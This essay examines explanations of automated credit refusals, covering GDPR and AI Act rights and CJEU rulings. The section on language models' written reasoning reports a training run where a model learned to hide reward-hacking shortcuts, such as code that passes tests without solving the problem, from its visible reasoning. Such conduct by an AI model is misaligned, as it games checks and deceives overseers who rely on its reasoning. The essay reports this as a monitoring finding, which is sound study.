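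Rerunning the model doesn't show why the network's cutoff is three, and the answer may be out of date by the time she reapplies if the bank has retrained the network. Rudin adds that the smallest change to the data may differ from person to person. Blame belongs to the people who chose and tested the network, and an account of what they did would be more useful than any formula.

INSEAD Knowledge is less critical of approximations and recommends them to companies that choose a black box, partly because they help developers improve the model. That seems reasonable for developers, who can check anything an approximation leads them to suspect against the network itself. A refused applicant can't check the network, so an explanation meant for her needs to meet a higher standard.

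### Whether people use explanations well

Even a true explanation can lead to worse decisions. Katherine Kellogg of MIT and three colleagues studied how employees at Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, decide how many products to send to each store. Brown describes the results in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. For half of the decisions, employees got advice from a simple weighted average of the last three weeks' sales, and for the other half, from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays.

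The employees accepted the complex model's advice more often. When the simple one surprised them, they made up stories about what had gone wrong and overruled it. Where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves and lower revenue.

Readability alone may not explain the effect. The researchers think it came from the complex model's obscurity combined with the employees' knowledge that their colleagues had helped develop and test it. The models also used different data. Still, the study gives banks reason to doubt that loan officers will use a scorecard better just because they can read it.

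Explanations can also create too much confidence. Rehman (2026, *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, each about a system they had used. People who thought their system explained itself well were more likely to feel they understood it, and those who felt they understood it were more likely to trust it. Trust was even more strongly associated with believing that the system was accurate. But the survey didn't measure whether the systems were accurate, so people with misplaced confidence could have given the same answers as people with good reason to trust their system.

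Rehman cites research in which explanations raised people's confidence in AI outputs without making their judgments more accurate. Other work he cites suggests that explanations help mainly when people can use them to check the answer. The woman whose file contained somebody else's missed payments could check the explanation she was given, but most applicants can't check a claim that their "overall profile" was too risky.

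### When a language model writes out its reasoning

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, often write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike a post hoc explanation, this reasoning can affect the answer, but Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how training can make it less trustworthy. In one training run, Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn a good score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

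Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and did not lead to a production model. Words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26 percent more common. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought cheating was declining. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. Even at the start of training, though, the model left about one shortcut in nine out of its reasoning.

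## What the law requires companies to explain

If the bank operates in the European Union, the GDPR restricts its use of automated refusals and requires it to tell applicants certain things about those refusals. The rules are in four articles and a recital, a paragraph in the law's preamble. Recitals help judges interpret a law but are not binding.

### The GDPR's rules on automated decisions

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A poorly targeted offer from a shop would rarely have such an effect.

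The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: a company may make such decisions with the person's express consent, when a contract makes them necessary, or when EU or national law authorises them. If the bank relies on consent or a contract, it must at least let the applicant ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision, but Article 22 doesn't mention an explanation.

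Articles 13, 14 and 15 require the bank to tell the applicant that it makes automated decisions of this kind and to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences for her. Article 13 applies when the bank collects data from her, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when she asks what it holds about her.

Only Recital 71 uses the word "explanation". Its list of safeguards includes the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

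### The dispute when Hume wrote

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman read the GDPR as giving people a right to explanation, while Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi denied that it did. The text offers support for both readings. It requires companies to provide meaningful information about a system's logic, and such information is hardly meaningful to a refused applicant if she still can't understand the refusal. Recital 71 also explicitly mentions an explanation. But lawmakers copied the recital's other safeguards into Article 22 and left the explanation out.

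*Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (Kim and Routledge, 2021) also summarises the sceptics' argument about timing. Before a decision, a company can explain only how its system works in general, because there is no decision yet to explain. Wachter and her colleagues thought the GDPR mainly regulated what companies do before they process people's data, and so guaranteed only this general explanation. On their reading, the bank could tell the applicant in advance that it predicts default from income, debts and missed payments, and would not have to give her further reasons after refusing her.

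Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that this reading was too rigid, and that the GDPR, read flexibly and alongside human rights law, does entitle people to an explanation after a decision. Article 15 seems to support them, since an applicant can ask for access to her information after a refusal, when there is a particular decision to explain. But its wording on the logic involved is the same as in Articles 13 and 14, which sceptics took as a sign that it required nothing more.

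Hume read the right as concerning the procedures for building and governing a whole system. That reading was closer to the sceptics' view and was reasonable in August 2018. But European data protection regulators had already issued guidance telling companies to find simple ways to explain the rationale for a decision or the criteria behind it. The guidance did not require them to disclose the full algorithm.

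### When a credit score is itself a decision

In October 2018, two months after Hume's essay appeared, a woman identified only as OQ complained to a German data protection authority. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

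If this defence had worked, OQ might have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA said it had decided nothing, and the lender, which had made a decision, generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA calculated its scores. On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused applicants with inadequate scores.

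The judges also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the applicant never invokes it. They left it to the German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception for SCHUFA. For the applicant in the running example, a vendor that sells the bank a secret credit score may itself owe her an explanation under the ruling.

By then, support for a right to explanation was growing. The Dutch research programme AlgoSoc noted that Advocate General Pikamäe, who advised the judges on the case, had interpreted "meaningful information" to include the reasons for a particular result. The CJEU decided that point only in its next major case on credit scoring.

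### The €10 phone contract

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. She asked why, but Dun & Bradstreet's reply did not explain the refusal. It suggested that her credit was very good and said that the company had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

A court-appointed expert in Vienna thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

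The CJEU settled the main dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. The judges held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated process works and the result it produced. They reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. Recital 71, which mentions an explanation but isn't binding, supported this conclusion.

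The judges said a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used. A complex formula, or a detailed description of every step, would not be concise and intelligible enough. The company can't escape the duty to explain by saying that its system is too complicated.

Hume was therefore right that the GDPR doesn't entitle people to a list of every input's weight. But the judges meant the procedures that turn a particular person's data into a result. A bank that documented how it built, tested and approved its model would still have to explain why it refused a particular applicant.

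Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on an Austrian law that generally denied people access to information when disclosure would endanger a trade secret. The judges ruled that a country can't rule out access in advance. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

### What the refused applicant can ask for

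The applicant with three missed payments can ask for a copy of her personal data. If one of those missed payments was somebody else's, she can have the record corrected. She can also request an explanation of the refusal and use it to argue her case to an employee with the power to intervene. None of this guarantees her the loan, since the employee may uphold the refusal.

The judgments don't cover every way the bank might answer her request for an explanation, so some of the assessments below are inferences from the CJEU's reasoning.

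| The bank's answer | Would it satisfy the GDPR? |
|---|---|
| "You did not meet our lending criteria." | No. She can't tell which of her data the bank used or how. |
| The network's code and all its numbers | No. She couldn't understand them. |
| A report on how the bank tests and approves models | Not alone. It doesn't explain her result. |
| "Each missed payment added 1.5 points to your risk." | Doubtful. The network did not calculate her risk this way. |
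| "We used your income, debts and three missed payments. With two, we would have approved you." | Probably, if these are the data the bank used and the claim is true. |

The last answer follows the judges' suggestion that a national court could accept an explanation of how far a change in someone's data would have changed the result. The bank can find this out by rerunning her application with changed data, even on a neural network. EU data protection law therefore doesn't force the bank to use an interpretable model, but the words "actually applied" make it risky to rely on a post hoc explanation that only approximates the network.

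### The AI Act's additional right

The bank might have a loan officer make the final decision. If she approves whatever the model recommends, the bank will struggle to argue that Article 22 doesn't apply. If she weighs the prediction against other evidence and sometimes overrules it, the decision is no longer solely automated.

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The deployer, the organisation using the system, must provide them. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act. It applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

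Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that the annex includes systems for assessing people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it adds little for applicants whom a bank refuses automatically and more for those whose loan officer consulted a model.

The European consumer organisation BEUC had campaigned for the right to an explanation. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that an explanation should cover the system's purpose and the specific data it used, as well as the fact that a company used AI, so that people can recognise when a company has violated their rights. The legal article that grants the right is much less detailed.

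It is also unclear when borrowers can start relying on Article 86. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept 2 August 2026 as the AI Act's general start date but postponed the main requirements for the systems in that annex until 2 December 2027. Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* places Article 86 in a chapter on monitoring and remedies, which lawmakers did not postpone, so the article appears to apply already.

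A bank could reply that its model doesn't yet count as high-risk, because the provision that classifies these systems as high-risk is among those postponed. It could also point out that the amended Act exempts high-risk systems already in use before the new date unless their design later changes significantly. On its face, this exemption covers Article 86 too, so a private bank that keeps the same design might never owe an explanation under that article. Judges will probably have to decide whether lawmakers intended this.

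When the European Commission proposed the delay, Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch warned that someone could be refused a loan because of a biased model without her knowledge or consent, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). The delay postpones duties that would make developers look for bias before anyone complains. Applicants keep their right to an explanation under the GDPR, but those who suspect nothing may never ask for one.

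### American credit law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires financial firms to give customers reasons for their decisions, as Kim and Routledge note. The duty depends on the type of decision, much as Robbins thinks it should, so a lender can't avoid it by involving a loan officer. However, the Act covers only credit, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR also covers automated decisions about matters such as recruitment.

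The American rule has influenced which models lenders choose, and lenders were dealing with Hume's question before the GDPR applied. Shortly before the regulation became applicable, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote that financial institutions often favoured simple linear models because the law required them to explain decisions such as credit refusals.

A duty to give reasons doesn't ensure that customers get useful ones. In 2019, David Hansson's Apple Card credit limit was twenty times higher than his wife Jamie's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm. Goldman Sachs, Apple's partner, later said it didn't base decisions on factors like gender. Kim and Routledge argue that Jamie deserved an explanation of how the system had set her limit, including the specific features it used.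 Even if Goldman Sachs's statement was true, it could have left her unable to tell whether her limit was a mistake.

American law has also given more weight to trade secrets in at least one important case. According to IAPP, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that a prisoner had no right to inspect the workings of a tool that predicted crime, because of the owner's intellectual property rights. CK had a stronger claim to an explanation over her phone contract, although she had less at stake than the prisoner did.

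### Kim and Routledge's argument from consent

Tae Wan Kim and Bryan Routledge, of Carnegie Mellon University, argue that companies have a moral duty to explain their algorithms' decisions, whatever the law requires. They start from informed consent. When a customer lets a company use her data, she agrees to a particular use based on what the company has told her about it.

Machine learning makes that advance description incomplete, because companies may use data in ways that customers can't predict when they accept the terms. Kim and Routledge recall a father who complained that Target had sent his daughter, a high school student, coupons for baby clothes. She was pregnant, and Target had inferred this from her online activity.

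Kim and Routledge think that consent to such open-ended uses has to rest partly on trust. A company that is willing to explain itself later gives customers a unique assurance that it deserves their trust, so the reasons for requiring consent also support a right to later explanations.

They derive two rights from this. Someone whom an algorithm has harmed or wronged can demand a "remedial explanation" of what happened and why. Even someone who has suffered no harm can demand an "updating explanation" of how the company has used her data since she agreed. Their example is a business student who has used a job search site for a year and begins to wonder how it chooses her results. This second right goes further than Doshi-Velez and colleagues, who would require some ground for suspecting an error.

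The argument fits shops and search engines better than banks. Kim and Routledge accept that the right loses much of its basis where a company doesn't need consent, and a bank may be able to rely on the GDPR's contract exception. A refused borrower has a stronger argument from fairness, which Kim and Routledge also endorse. Explanations are also probably not the only way to earn trust. A good independent audit might reassure the business student more than an explanation written by the company, though it wouldn't tell her why she saw a particular job.

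### The conflict with privacy

An explanation for one person may expose information about others. *Show Us the Data* (Grant and Wischik, 2020) argues that the rights to privacy and explanation fundamentally conflict, because nobody can properly explain a machine-learning system's output without examining the data it learned from. A customer may accept a general explanation from a bank she trusts, but if she sues the bank, she will want proof that the explanation is true and will eventually demand the original training records, because anonymised ones won't satisfy her.

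CK's case developed much as Grant and Wischik had predicted. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave her seemed to be false, and the expert's proposed check involved a year of scores, which raised the question of other people's privacy. As with trade secrets, the CJEU required the company to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing rights. Grant and Wischik had been sceptical of private review by a judge, though they acknowledged that it was untested.

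Their conclusion is too strong for the question a refused borrower is most likely to ask, which is whether one fewer missed payment would have changed the result. A court's expert needs only her file and access to the model to answer that. The expert would need the bank's 50,000 old loans to find out why the network treats a third missed payment as so serious, or whether the data came from a branch that discriminated. Even then, the expert could examine those loans without showing them to her, although she would have to trust the expert's report.

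Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues (2024) take a more moderate view in *Towards algorithm auditing*. They write that making a model more explainable may affect privacy, and that the right balance depends partly on the use and the jurisdiction.

Outcome tests also raise a privacy problem because they can require sensitive data, such as customers' ethnicity. The EU's 2026 amendments allow companies to use such data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, won't work. Companies must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete them after correcting the bias. A bank that buys its credit model from a vendor can use this exception to test the model's results, but the exception doesn't require it to.
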